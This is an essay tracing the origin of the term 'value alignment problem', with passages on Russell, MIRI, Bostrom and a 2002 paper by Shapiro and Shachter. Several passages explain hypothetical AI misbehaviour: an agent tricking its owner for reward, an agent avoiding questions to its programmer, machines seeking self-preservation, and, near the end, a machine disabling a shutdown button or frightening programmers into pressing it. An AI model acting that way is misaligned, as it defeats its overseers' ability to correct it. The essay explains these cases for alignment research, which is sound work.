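# Whether Stuart Russell coined the term "value alignment problem"

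## The phrase, the claim about its origin, and the terms it replaced

The value alignment problem is the problem of making an artificial intelligence (AI) system's objectives match human values. Accounts of the field often credit the name to Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. The credit is based largely on a 2014 essay he wrote for the website Edge. One difficulty with this attribution is that a 2002 paper already had "value alignment" in its title.

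The claim that Russell coined "value alignment problem" has a strong form and a weak one. The strong form comes from Arbital, an online reference largely written by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000 as the Singularity Institute. According to Arbital's *AI alignment*, the term "was coined by Stuart Russell" for the "primary subproblem" of aligning an AI's preferences with human preferences, or with an idealized version of them. Arbital uses "AI alignment" for the whole subject of building advanced machines that have good effects when run, and keeps Russell's term for one part of it. The sentence crediting Russell gives no year and cites none of his writing.

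The revision history at LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, includes an older version of the Arbital entry that lacks the sentence crediting Russell and uses "value alignment theory" as a name for the entire field. A later rewrite added the credit, gave the field a broader name, and kept "value alignment" for only part of it. The writer was therefore sorting out terminology when adding the credit, and nothing in the entry suggests a search for earlier uses.

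The weaker claim, that Russell has used the phrase, appears on the website of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre based in Cambridge. Its page on the subject introduces the problem of giving AI systems the goals or "values" needed for things to turn out well from a human point of view, then adds: "Stuart Russell has called this the value alignment problem." A single document in which Russell uses the phrase is enough to prove this, even if someone else used it first. The claim that he coined it is easier to refute, since one earlier use by someone else for the same problem would disprove it. Russell's Berkeley centre leads one half of the project that the page describes, so the Leverhulme Centre was presumably well placed to make the stronger claim. But this is a line of website copy, and it would be a mistake to read it as a denial that Russell coined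 the phrase.

### The problem behind the phrase

Suppose a machine has 10 units of effort to divide between tidying a warehouse and keeping out of the way of the people who work there. Each unit spent on tidying adds a point to the machine's score. Keeping out of the way adds nothing, although it matters a great deal to the workers. The machine can get the maximum score of 10 only by putting all its effort into tidying and none into keeping out of the way, and it can do this without malfunctioning.

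Now suppose the result is really worth x times y to the people in the warehouse, because they want both things and neither is much use alone. An even split is worth 25 to them. A more competent machine leaves them worse off. A mediocre one that only pushes x up to 7 leaves them with 21, a better one that reaches 9 leaves them with 9, and a perfect one leaves them with nothing.

Adding the missing item to the score, say as x + wy, where w is a weight, does not work either. If w is below 1, the best score still comes from putting everything into tidying. If w is above 1, it comes from putting everything into keeping clear, and the warehouse stays a mess. If w is exactly 1, every split scores the same. The score has to have the right shape as well as include what people care about, and most people could not write down the shape of their own preferences.

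The worry is much older than the name. The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) gave two examples of it in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*. In the first, a machine learns from war games how to direct a real war. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may find a policy that wins on points but sacrifices the country's survival. In the second, a bottle factory runs for maximum productivity and bankrupts its owner with unsalable bottles before the owner learns that production should have stopped six months earlier.

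Wiener's conclusion is conditional, though people who quote it tend to drop the condition. He argued that if we use a machine whose operation we cannot efficiently interfere with once it has started, because it acts too fast and irrevocably, we need to make certain beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine" is what we actually want and not a mere likeness of it. He did not regard this as a remote prospect, and pointed to checkers programs that could beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play. The substance of the value alignment problem was thus in print by May 1960, although Wiener wrote of "purpose" and gave the problem no name. Russell therefore cannot be credited with the idea, and the dispute is only about the term.

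### The names already in use

Before "value alignment" became common, people working on the problem used at least four other terms, none of which means quite the same thing.

The oldest of these terms is Friendly AI. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a near-book-length document dated 15 June 2001, defined it as the production of "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" in AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. The glossary lists three uses of the term: the field of study, an AI that its makers designed to be Friendly, and an AI that actually is. The term had already appeared in a short article, *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), on 3 May, and by 28 May Yudkowsky had sent a draft of the longer document to a mailing list for comment.

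Friendly AI is broader than value alignment in that it names a discipline and its hoped-for product as well as a problem. Its standard also differs, because Friendliness is about benefit and harm. A machine whose objectives matched those of a cruel owner would share that owner's values but would not be Friendly. Friendly AI is narrower in another respect, because Yudkowsky's definition leaves out simple machines. The warehouse machine falls outside the definition because it makes no plans about the wider world, even though its objective fails to match what people value.

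Value learning came ten years later, in Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011). Dewey began by criticizing reinforcement learning, which trains a system by giving it rewards. He argued that such a system pursues reward, which is not what humans want, so a very capable one would often act against human goals. He instead proposed "value learners", agents that start without knowing their utility function (the rule that gives each outcome a score, which the agent tries to maximize) and infer it from evidence. LessWrong's *Value Learning* explains that the designer supplies a set of candidate utility functions, each with a probability that depends on what the agent has observed, and the agent acts on their weighted average.

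*Superintelligence 21*, a set of notes from an online reading group, illustrates the difference between a reinforcement learner and a value learner with an owner who says "friendly" whenever the AI does something good. A reinforcement learner may come to pursue the sound of the word, and would then gain by tricking the owner into saying it. A value learner treats the word as evidence of something else, so tricking the owner would only make that evidence less reliable.

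Value learning is a method that might solve the value alignment problem. Dewey's definition covers learning *any* initially unknown utility function, provided that the designer specifies what counts as evidence about it. If that specification is bad, an agent could learn flawlessly and still end up with objectives nobody wants. Programmers who somehow managed to write human values down correctly by hand would have solved the value alignment problem without value learning. The idea of value learning also predates the term. Yudkowsky's 2001 glossary describes an AI whose top-level goals are probabilistic hypotheses about what Friendliness is, with the programmers' statements as evidence.

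The two remaining terms come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, or at least most readers met them in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The book defines the control problem as "the problem of how to control what the superintelligence would do", where a superintelligence is a machine that surpasses human brains in general intelligence. Chapter 9 divides possible solutions into motivation selection, which shapes the machine's goals, and capability control, which limits what it can do, for example by isolating it from the outside world or setting tripwires that shut it down.

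Only the second family concerns value alignment. A hostile superintelligence in a secure box is under control but not aligned with anybody. Wiener's conditional fits this division well, since people have some control while they can still step in, and everything depends on the machine's purpose once they can't. The control problem concerns only superintelligence, while a value alignment problem can arise in a bottle factory. Arbital objects to the term "control problem" for another reason, that it sounds adversarial, as if the machine already pointed in a bad direction and its makers had to wrestle with it.

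Value loading is the closest of the four terms to value alignment and the hardest to define. In Bostrom's chapter 12 it is the problem of getting values into an AI as its goals. *Superintelligence 20*, from the same reading group, lists candidate methods such as writing the values by hand, selecting for them as evolution does, and rewarding good behaviour. Bostrom's list also includes value learning. A commenter there separated three tasks that people often confuse, which are deciding what we want, writing it down formally, and causing an AI to be motivated by it. The commenter counted only the third as value loading. Another replied that nearly all the difficulty lies in the first two. Value alignment covers all three, because a mistake at any stage leaves the machine's objectives different from human values. The term value loading draws attention to the process of installing values, which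 can go wrong in its own ways.

A post called *Cake, or death!* shows how. Its agent does not know which utility function is correct, and picks the action a with the highest value of:

sum over worlds w of p(w | e, a) × [sum over utility functions u of u(w) × p(u is correct | w)]

Here e is the evidence so far. The agent thinks it equally likely that it should value cakes or deaths, at one point each. It can make one cake or three deaths, and it can first ask its programmer which is better without losing points. An early version of the formula let the agent judge the results of asking by its present, undecided values. Asking then has an expected worth of 1, since half the time the agent makes a single cake that it now values at only one half. Producing three deaths without asking is worth 1.5, so the agent does not ask. The formula above fixes this by making the correct values depend on the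 world in which the programmer answers, which raises the worth of asking to 2. But if the agent can predict that the answer will be "cake", asking is worth only 1, and it prefers not to ask. The proposed fix is a rule that no action by the agent may change its expected judgment of which values are correct.

Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, dealt with the same danger, an agent that manipulates the process by which it gets its values, and treated "value selection", "value learning" and "value loading" as names for one thing. Yudkowsky (2015), in *The Value Loading Problem*, described that problem as constructing superintelligences that want outcomes beneficial for intelligent life over the long run. Arbital's *Value alignment problem* defines the value alignment problem as producing sufficiently advanced machine intelligences that want to do beneficial things and not harmful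 ones. In this case at least, the label changed while the definition stayed very nearly the same.

### Three senses of "coining"

In the 2015 essay, Yudkowsky credited "value loading problem" to Bostrom, but Dewey had used the shorter term "value loading" well over a year before Bostrom's book. It appears in Dewey's *Value loading*, a text for the internal wiki of the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre that Bostrom directed. A post of 29 October 2012 links to the text's sequel, *Cake, or death!*, so both existed by then. A reader of the copy of *Value loading* on LessWrong remarked on never having seen the term before. Dewey may have heard the term from Bostrom in conversation, or Bostrom from Dewey. Yudkowsky's credit may still be right in the sense that matters to most readers, because Bostrom's book established the term as the name of a problem.

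"Coined" can mean at least three things, and each needs its own evidence.

- **First use** is writing the words before anyone else. The evidence is the earliest dated document that contains them, and the claim stands only until someone finds an older one.
- **Naming** is making the words the name of this problem. That takes a dated text which both describes the problem and attaches the phrase to it as a label, in a definition or a heading, say. A remark in passing that a machine's values should align with ours would not do.
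- **Being the source of adoption** is being the person from whom others took the term. Here the best evidence is what the adopters wrote at the time, in citations, acknowledgements or letters. The order of dates is weaker, because two writers can draw on the same conversation.

That last possibility is plausible. In his acknowledgements, Bostrom thanks Russell, Yudkowsky, Dewey and Armstrong, among dozens of others, for discussions, and concedes that the influences on the book "are too many to fully document". Ideas from the work in progress had also reached a wider audience before publication. A phrase can pass through several people in such a circle before anyone prints it.

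Memory cannot reliably fill the gap either. In the comments on *Proper value learning through indifference*, a post of June 2014, one participant suspected they had coined the phrase "Cake or Death problem" at a workshop. Another replied that it had come out of an old discussion at the Oxford institute. The first accepted that the phrase went back to at least 2012, but said they had what felt like an actual memory of inventing it at a fairly recent MIRI workshop. They suggested that they might have read the phrase and remembered it without realizing, or that the name was so obvious that more than one person would think of it. Both explanations apply even more to "value alignment", which joins two ordinary words, whereas "Cake or Death" comes from a comedy sketch.

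## The case that Russell named the problem in 2014

In November 2014 the website Edge published *The Myth Of AI*, a talk by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, and invited replies of up to 500 words. Lanier (2014) argued that the mythology around AI does more harm than the technology does. He gave the example of cheap drones that fly around killing people. In his view, it hardly matters whether disaffected teenagers or an AI program sends them out, because the problem is the drones, and talk of runaway AI distracts from it.

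Russell's short Edge essay *Of myths and moonshine* (2014) is the best evidence that he named the problem. It defends the worry about AI and uses the words "value alignment problem" in its final paragraph.

### The argument of the Edge essay

In September 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford called the hope of getting power from atoms "moonshine." Leo Szilard thought of the neutron chain reaction the next day. Russell's point was that expert confidence in an impossibility can last only hours, not the centuries that the roboticist Rodney Brooks, another respondent, had suggested. Russell conceded that this does not prove AI will end the world, but he thought it was enough to have a convincing argument that the chance is more than infinitesimal. He also thought Lanier's respondents had mostly attacked weaker arguments, such as those based on Moore's law or on machines spontaneously turning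 evil.

Russell's own argument requires only a machine that makes good decisions, meaning ones with high expected utility under a utility function that the human designer presumably supplies. Russell saw two difficulties. First, the designer may supply a function that is not fully "aligned with the values of the human race", and those values are hard to pin down. Second, any sufficiently capable system will try to keep itself in existence and to acquire computing power and physical resources, because these help with whatever task it has.

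*Three misconceptions in Edge.org’s conversation on “The Myth of AI”*, a MIRI post on the same debate, illustrates self-preservation with a machine whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi. The machine does best by turning everything available into computers and removing anyone who might interfere. The two difficulties are much worse together than apart. People can switch off a machine that has a bad goal but can't resist them, and a machine that protects itself in order to do what people really want is not much of a threat.

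Russell explained the danger of an incomplete goal in mathematical terms. If a system optimizes over n variables but its objective depends on only k of them, it will often push the others to extreme values, and people may care about one of those variables.

If a self-driving car has 100 kilometres to go and its objective counts only travel time, its best speed is always the highest it can reach. If fuel use grows with the square of the speed and the trip burns 6 litres at 100 km/h, it burns 24 litres at 200 km/h, and 54 with a better engine that reaches 300 km/h. Fuel use goes to an extreme because it rises with speed, even though it isn't in the objective. Russell's "often" is needed because a variable unconnected with travel time, such as the volume of the radio, can stay the same.

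Russell thought a highly capable system could do irreversible harm without Lanier's drones, through an internet connection that gave it access to billions of screens and most infrastructure.

Russell rejected regulation of basic research as infeasible and misdirected. He proposed instead that the field change its goal from building pure intelligence to building intelligence that is "provably aligned with human values", and treat this as part of its ordinary work, as fusion researchers treat containment. In the next sentence, he wrote that practical considerations will oblige researchers to "solve the value alignment problem even for relatively unintelligent AI systems" if those systems work among people.

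### Whether the essay names the problem

The phrase is in the body of Russell's essay, so later writers did not mistake a forum poster's words for his, even though the headline of a LessWrong discussion of the essay also contained the phrase.

The essay also narrowly passes the test for naming. It describes a problem and attaches the phrase to it, but Russell used the phrase only once and did not define it. He wrote of "the" value alignment problem, as people do of something that already has a name. That wording is not decisive either way, since the previous sentence described the goal and a reply of about 500 words leaves little room for introducing terms.

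 The article is weak evidence, and the essay does not show whether Russell had invented the phrase or picked it up.

The phrase "even for relatively unintelligent AI systems" suggests why a new name was useful. Bostrom's control problem concerns only superintelligence, whereas Russell wanted a term that also covered household robots.

Nine months earlier, Russell had discussed the same problem, apparently without the name. The charity evaluator GiveWell interviewed him about the risks of AI, and its staff wrote up the main points in *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014). Russell doubted that anyone knew how to write a utility function that would never lead to unacceptable decisions. Teaching the machine by reward does not avoid the difficulty, because someone still has to define when the machine gets the reward. The only available model was child-rearing, which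 is far from perfect and may not carry over to machines. GiveWell put these points under the heading "Defining value", and the word "alignment" does not appear in the notes. Since GiveWell chose the wording, Russell may have used the term and GiveWell may have left it out. The simpler reading is that he adopted it between February and November.

The phrase did not catch on immediately. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, which Russell advised, reported on the essay on 8 December in *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* (2014). The report repeats the call for AI "provably aligned with human values" but does not use "value alignment problem". The research group AI Impacts, in *Stuart Russell’s description of AI risk*, reproduced the passage about utility functions and King Midas, which does not contain the phrase.

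By January 2017, Russell was getting credit for the name. A post on the politics blog Duck of Minerva described the problem as "known, pace Stuart Russell, as the 'Value Alignment Problem'", apparently using "pace" to mean "following", and then quoted the same Midas passage. The writer complained that people in AI, when pressed, usually took "value-aligned" to mean aligned with the user's values, although Russell had written about the values of the human race.

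### Russell's wording in 2015

Edge also asks its contributors one question a year, and the 2015 question was about machines that think. In his answer, Russell distinguished between being better at making decisions and making better decisions. A machine that turns the reachable universe into paper clips may be superb at making decisions, but its decisions are "still just plain dumb". He complained that AI researchers, like economists, treat the utility function as given from outside, so they never blame the system for a bad one.

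Russell concluded that "research on value alignment is well worth pursuing" and proposed inverse reinforcement learning as one way to do it, in which a machine watches someone act and works out what reward that person seems to be pursuing. A domestic robot that sees its owner make coffee every morning learns that coffee is desirable in some circumstances, without learning to want coffee itself. Russell also warned that small errors in value alignment might do more damage as machines become more capable.

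In the answer, Russell uses "value alignment" as the name of a line of research and "value misalignment" for what goes wrong without it, though he never uses the full phrase "value alignment problem". This is arguably better evidence that he named the problem than the single use in the earlier essay, because here he set out the difficulty, the term and a possible method together.

The research agenda that he helped write in the same month is much weaker evidence. In *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence*, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) listed useful work for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the effects of powerful technology. The list accompanied an open letter that later collected more than 8,000 signatures, and it had four technical headings: verification, validity, security and control. The value alignment problem falls under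 validity, which they summed up as "Did I build the right system?" Their example was a robot vacuum cleaner told to pick up as much dirt as possible, so it keeps dumping out its dirt and cleaning it up again.

The January version says, under validity, that nobody may be able to spell out human preferences across broad domains, which makes "aligning" an AI's values with ours difficult. It puts "aligning" in quotation marks and cites two MIRI reports, one titled *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*. It ends with the hope that AI would be "aligned with human interests". The later version, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016), keeps the quotation marks and the citations but drops that ending.

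So the agenda uses only the verb, and the quotation marks suggest that its authors still found the usage new or regarded it as someone else's. The citations support the claim that alignment is difficult. They don't identify the source of the word, but if they point to anyone, it is MIRI. The wording also can't be attributed to Russell in particular, because two other people had major input into the draft and many others commented on it, including Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director.

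Russell gave a public lecture at Trinity College, Cambridge, on 15 May 2015, according to CRASSH's announcement, *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence* (2015). The writer Calum Chace attended and reported in *Professor Stuart Russell's talk* that Russell did not expect constraints on a superintelligence to work and preferred to direct its motivations, "solving the value misalignment problem, he calls it".

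This is close to a first-hand report of Russell naming the problem, except that the word is "misalignment". Chace may have been quoting Russell or summarizing from memory. CSER, which hosted the lecture, called the review "excellent" three days later in *Stuart Russell Lecture Success* (2015), so the hosts saw nothing badly wrong with it.

A set of Russell's slides with the same title, *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*, supports Chace's report, though the file gives no date or occasion. Russell uses "Value misalignment" as the heading for King Midas and the sorcerer's apprentice, and "Value alignment" as the heading for inverse reinforcement learning, so both phrases are plainly names. One line reads "We need value alignment even for subintelligent systems", which is nearly the same as the sentence in the Edge essay, but without the word "problem". Another slide refers to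 "the problem of control", so Russell had not entirely replaced the older vocabulary.

Others soon described his work in the same terms. Krakovna (2015), in *Stuart Russell on the long-term future of AI*, listed "containment and value alignment" among the research problems that the lecture covered. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Stuart Russell*, recorded that the Future of Life Institute had recommended a grant of $342,727 for Russell's project "Value Alignment and Moral Metareasoning".

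### Bensinger's recollection

These documents show that Russell used the term publicly from late 2014 and soon adopted it as a label for his own research. They do not show that anyone else got it from him, and the main evidence for that is the memory of Rob Bensinger, a MIRI staff member.

In 2020 Bensinger recalled that Russell had suggested the term to MIRI in 2014, "before anyone started using it publicly". MIRI then chose "AI alignment" over "value alignment", partly to avoid equating the whole problem with value learning. Bensinger later gave another version, after a brief talk with Yudkowsky, in which Russell and MIRI were looking for a replacement for "the Friendly AI problem" and both disliked Bostrom's "control problem". Russell proposed "the alignment problem" in conversation, MIRI liked it, and both began to use it in public.

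The earlier version of the story implies that Russell's suggestion included the word "value", while the later one gives it as "the alignment problem". If the later wording is exact, the story is evidence that Russell was the source of "alignment", but it doesn't show where "value alignment problem" came from.

Bensinger advised readers to treat the later account with caution. Nate Soares, who co-wrote MIRI's research agenda and so was well placed to know, had skimmed the account and said that it did not "quite line up" with his own recollections, though it might be better than nothing. He was commenting on a long summary of MIRI's history and did not say which parts seemed wrong. His doubt may have nothing to do with Russell, but it means he can't be counted as a second witness.

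The accounts crediting Russell may also all go back to Yudkowsky's memory. Arbital, which says Russell coined the term, is largely Yudkowsky's work. Another forum user remembered hearing from Yudkowsky that Russell had named the problem, and Bensinger's later account also drew on Yudkowsky. It counts in the accounts' favour that people at MIRI were crediting an outsider with a word they might have claimed themselves, but Russell has reportedly denied coining the name.

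### The order of events in late 2014

Bensinger also reported that drafts of MIRI's research agenda used "Friendly AI" on 23 October 2014 and "aligned AI" by 20 November. If Russell's essay had appeared well before 20 November, MIRI could have taken the new word from it, and no private conversation would be needed to explain the change.

Bibliographies sometimes give Russell's essay the date of Lanier's talk, 14 November, which would leave MIRI six days. Russell must have written the essay after seeing other replies to the talk, because he answered Brooks and borrowed a phrase from Nathan Myhrvold, another respondent.

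MIRI published its comments on the debate on 18 November and mentioned Russell only in a later update, saying he "has now added a nice reply". The original post ended with the paragraph its author agreed with most, which was by the writer Pamela McCorduck. Russell's essay was much closer to MIRI's views, so it had probably not been published yet. LessWrong readers shared the essay in the discussion thread for 24–30 November, and one regretted that it had come out so much later than the other replies.

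| Date in 2014 | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 October | MIRI's draft agenda uses "Friendly AI" |
| 14 November | Date on Lanier's talk at Edge |
| 18 November | MIRI comments on the debate, at first without mentioning Russell |
| 20 November | By this date, MIRI's draft uses "aligned AI" |
| 24–30 November | LessWrong readers share Russell's essay |
| December | MIRI releases its agenda, which defines "aligned" |

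MIRI therefore had at most about two days to read the essay and change its draft, and the essay may not have appeared until after the change. The switch happened sometime within a 28-day period. If every day were equally likely, the chance that it fell in the last two would be 1 in 14. That is only a rough guide, since an essay by a prominent computer scientist could have prompted a quick revision, and replacing a term takes minutes. Still, a suggestion from Russell some weeks earlier fits the dates better. It would explain why MIRI changed its private drafts at about the time Russell was writing, and why both used the word in public within weeks of each other.

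The same dates fit other explanations, though. Bensinger noted that MIRI had written of systems "reliably aligned with the intentions of its programmers" before it gave up "Friendly AI", so MIRI could have shortened its own phrase. Russell was in contact with people at MIRI and could have heard the word from them, which would fit a MIRI draft coming before his essay. Or both could have heard it from someone else. The dates of the drafts also come from Bensinger, so they are not fully independent of the recollection they seem to support. Establishing that Russell made the suggestion would take a letter, an email or meeting notes from before 20 November 2014.

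## The case that he did not: earlier papers, a reported denial and a rival claim

The earlier paper with "value alignment" in its title is Daniel Shapiro and Ross Shachter's *User-agent value alignment* (2002). It appeared in *Safe Learning Agents*, a symposium of AAAI, the main American society for AI research. Other papers in the symposium covered safe reinforcement learning, safe adaptation in cars and safe learning in primates. The phrase was therefore already in print among people trying to make autonomous machines safe.

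### What Shapiro and Shachter proved

They started from the principal-agent problem, which economists use to study delegation without trust. A principal wants something done and relies on an agent who has other aims. A homeowner who pays a builder by the day, for example, gives the builder a reason to work slowly. The usual remedy is an incentive, such as a fixed price, that makes it in the agent's interest to do what the principal wants.

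Shapiro and Shachter added that the two sides may "lack a common problem frame". A passenger thinks about comfort and getting to a meeting, while a car's computer has only its sensor readings and a short list of manoeuvres. The passenger can't give the computer a list of preferences, because it can't represent most of them. Shapiro and Shachter identified conditions necessary for trust between two such parties and proved that it is always possible to create them. Their proof is constructive, meaning that it gives a procedure for doing so.

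*Adaptive Interfaces for Value-Driven Agents*, a 2003 follow-up by Shapiro and Gervasio, summarized the procedure and cited a 2001 work by Shapiro for the result. It distinguished two kinds of alignment. Structural alignment means the machine can affect the user's utility only through features that the machine also cares about. Functional alignment means the machine always chooses the action the user would prefer. Once a designer has established structural alignment, a suitable reward function produces functional alignment.

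A few lines of algebra show why. Let x be the situation as the machine perceives it, y the situation as the user cares about it, and U(y) the user's utility. Under structural alignment, once x is fixed, the machine's action a makes no further difference to y. The designers then set the machine's reward R(x) equal to the utility that the user expects when the machine perceives x. For any action a:

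expected reward = sum over x of p(x | a) × R(x) = sum over x of p(x | a) × (expected U(y) given x) = expected utility of the user

The action that is best for the machine is therefore also best for the user, even though the machine knows nothing about y.

One of the simulated drivers in the 2003 paper carries an imaginary goldfish bowl. Suppose its passenger values a dry trip at 10 and a spill at 0, and that hard braking spills the water four times in ten and gentle braking once in ten. The designers set the rewards to the expected values, 6 for hard braking and 9 for gentle braking, so the car brakes gently even though it has no concept of fish. But if one lane is full of potholes and the reward ignores the choice of lane, the car can spill the water without losing any reward. Structural alignment has then failed, and the designers need to add something like a vibration sensor and reassess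 the rewards.

The procedure always works because, in the worst case, x can include everything the machine observes and does. The drawback is the number of questions the user has to answer. The car in Shapiro and Gervasio's experiments had six actions and could detect cars in six surrounding positions. Even without counting speeds or distances, that allows 64 patterns of traffic and 384 combinations of pattern and action. Shapiro and Gervasio admitted that the assessment could become "quite large" without good substitute features.

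### How close this is to Russell's problem

The resemblance is strong. Russell warned about leaving variables out of the objective, which is a failure of structural alignment because the machine can affect people through those variables. He also wanted his term to cover relatively unintelligent systems, so it includes a car that picks the wrong lane.

Shapiro and Shachter's work differs from Russell's, though. Their machine had a single user, while Russell wrote about the values of the human race. Their procedure needs someone who can say what each situation is worth, but the first difficulty Russell raised was that human values are hard to pin down. Shapiro's driving agents also had little opportunity to do anything drastic, because programmers specified the permitted manoeuvres and the agents used the reward only to choose among them. A "reckless" driver earned points for near misses, but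 its program stopped it from hitting the car in front. Nobody could write a safe list of options in advance for the highly capable systems that worried Russell.

A 2004 paper at another AAAI symposium brought this line of work closer to the wording of Russell's later Edge essay, which called for intelligence "provably aligned with human values". The paper argued that people hesitate to use autonomous systems because they seem risky, and that the problem is communication more than the machine's skills. It argued that a machine with a better representation of its user's interests would make choices with fewer unintended effects. It then turned the goal of aligning a machine's objective function with human utility into a practical method for building agents that provably act in their users' interests.

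Shapiro and Shachter therefore have a better claim than Russell to "value alignment" as a term for fitting a machine's objective to what a person values. Their claim to the full phrase is less clear. They presented their problem as a version of the principal-agent problem, and Shapiro and Gervasio described value alignment as "a method of bridging this gap" between what humans and machines can sense. They used the term for the remedy, whereas Russell used it for the difficulty. Russell so has a claim to the three-word phrase, but it is weak because adding "problem" to an existing technical term takes very little invention.

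### Whether Russell took the phrase from them

The 2002 paper would be stronger evidence that Russell did not coin the term if he had read it. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety* thought it plausible that the paper was a cause of Russell's wording in 2014, "or not". The commenter also said that the paper never really caught on and had 18 citations to date. The comment mentions a book from October 2020, so the paper had averaged at most about one citation a year.

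Russell could have read the paper despite its few citations, but no citation of it by him has come to light, nor has any record of contact between him and Shapiro or Shachter. If his group's later work suggests any source, it is economics. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a 2016 paper by Russell and three colleagues, offered "a formal definition of the value alignment problem". It defined the problem as a game between a human and a robot in which both receive the human's reward, but the robot does not know at the start what that reward is. The best strategies include teaching by the human and active learning by the robot. In Shapiro's work, by contrast, the designers decide the reward before they put the machine to work.

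Dylan Hadfield-Menell, the paper's first author, compared value alignment with the principal-agent problem in his *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* slides. In them, the principal-agent problem involves a basic misalignment because humans have differing objectives, whereas misalignment in a machine comes mainly from extrapolation, when the system has to apply its objective to situations its designers did not have in mind. This comparison is an obvious place to cite Shapiro and Shachter, but the work Hadfield-Menell cites for a misaligned principal-agent problem, also from 2002, is by the economist Baker.

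In any case, the shared framing is weak evidence of borrowing. *Incomplete Contracts*, a paper on AI and contract theory, calls the principal-agent problem a "clear analogue" of AI alignment that economists and legal scholars have long studied. Anyone who knows some economics and thinks about delegating work to a machine is likely to think of the comparison.

Russell also did not need Shapiro's paper to arrive at the word "value". In Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, he explained that he uses it in the technical sense common to economics, AI and operations research, where it is roughly a synonym for utility and applies to "anything from pizza to paradise". Shapiro has a similar background, with a doctorate in management science and engineering from Stanford and a master's degree in AI from MIT, according to SERC's *Daniel Shapiro*, a profile from a systems engineering research centre. The two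 could therefore have joined "value" to "alignment" independently. On the present evidence that is more likely than borrowing, though a single email could change that conclusion.

### "Alignment" as an ordinary word

The other half of the phrase, "alignment", was also in wide use. Baker's analysis of performance pay separates the scale of a performance measure, which is how strongly it responds to a worker's effort, from its alignment, which is whether it responds to the kinds of effort that are valuable to the employer. If a company pays sales staff for each telephone call, doubling the rate will produce more calls, but it won't help if the calls don't lead to sales. This problem with paying employees is very similar to the problem with a badly chosen reward function.

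Sociologists used the word "alignment" earlier. *Interpersonal and socio-cultural alignment*, a 2025 post on the linguistics blog Language Log, traces it to "Aligning actions", a 1976 paper by Randall Stokes and John Hewitt. They used it both for how people align their conduct with one another when they do something together and for how people try to keep conduct aligned with what their culture expects. The post's writer thought the second sense was "exactly what is now meant" in discussions of AI.

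That overstates the likeness. Stokes and Hewitt were mainly interested in talk that repairs a gap between behaviour and expectations, such as apologies, excuses and disclaimers. A man who arrives late and blames the traffic has performed an aligning action, even though the excuse doesn't change what he did. Someone working on value alignment wants to change what the machine pursues, preferably before it does any damage, and an excuse from the machine afterwards would not achieve that.

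The 1976 paper does not compete with Russell's claim in any of the three senses of coining, because it concerns a different problem and there is no sign that anyone in AI took the word from it. It does make a single inventor of the metaphor less likely. By 2014 "aligned" was an ordinary way to say that two sets of aims matched. A participant in the LessWrong thread *When was the term AI alignment coined* also noticed that MIRI papers from before the 2014 research agenda sometimes mentioned AI "aligned with human values" offhandedly, "as one choice of wording among many".

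### Russell's reported denial

The same thread contains the most direct evidence that Russell did not coin the term. A participant said they had just asked Russell at an event they co-hosted, where he was the speaker, and reported, "He says he did not coin the name of the problem." The participant did not name or date the event. A copy of the page stored in May 2024 lacks this answer, so the conversation probably took place about ten years or more after the Edge essay.

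The report is second-hand, and it includes neither the exact question nor Russell's own words. The thread is about "AI alignment", which is MIRI's term. If the participant asked Russell about that term, he could truthfully have said no and still have been the first to write "value alignment problem". But "the name of the problem" sounds more like a reference to Russell's phrase than to the name of a field. The participant immediately added that the idea goes back at least to Wiener, so either of them may also have confused the name with the idea.

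A denial is somewhat more credible than most recollections of who invented a term, since people seldom turn down credit they remember earning. Russell's reported denial also fits his 2014 reference to "the" value alignment problem. But he may have forgotten, been modest in front of an audience, or meant only that "value" and "alignment" were both old words. No statement by Russell himself about the origin of the name has come to light. The commenter who raised the 2002 paper observed that Russell never used "alignment" consistently and eventually settled on "the problem of control". That would be a little surprising if he considered "alignment" his own term, although researchers do abandon terms they coined.

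The denial need not contradict Rob Bensinger's memory that Russell suggested the term to MIRI, since Russell could have picked it up somewhere else. The two accounts conflict only if Bensinger meant that Russell invented the term, and he does not claim that in either version of his story.

### The claim made for "Corrigibility"

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a rival claim for their own work in *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, part of the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that they named the research problem of corrigibility "in the 2014 paper that also introduced the term 'AI alignment problem'". Before that, they say, they called the alignment problem the "friendly AI problem" and others called it the "control problem".

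The paper is Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues' *Corrigibility* (2015), which MIRI released in October 2014 and presented at an AAAI workshop the following January. It considers how a machine responds when its programmers have given it the wrong objective and want to fix it. A machine that maximizes a utility function normally has a reason to resist, because a new function would lead to outcomes that score worse by the old one. *Corrigibility* calls a machine corrigible if it tolerates or assists correction, does not manipulate or deceive its programmers, tends to repair its safety measures, and preserves the programmers' control even when it builds other machines.

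Their test case is a shutdown button. Suppose normal work is worth 10 points to a machine and there is an even chance that someone will press the button. If shutting down on command is worth 2, the machine's expected score is 6. Disabling the button at a loss of 1 point would raise that to 9. If shutting down is worth 20, the machine gains by frightening its programmers into pressing the button. Making both outcomes worth 10 removes both incentives.

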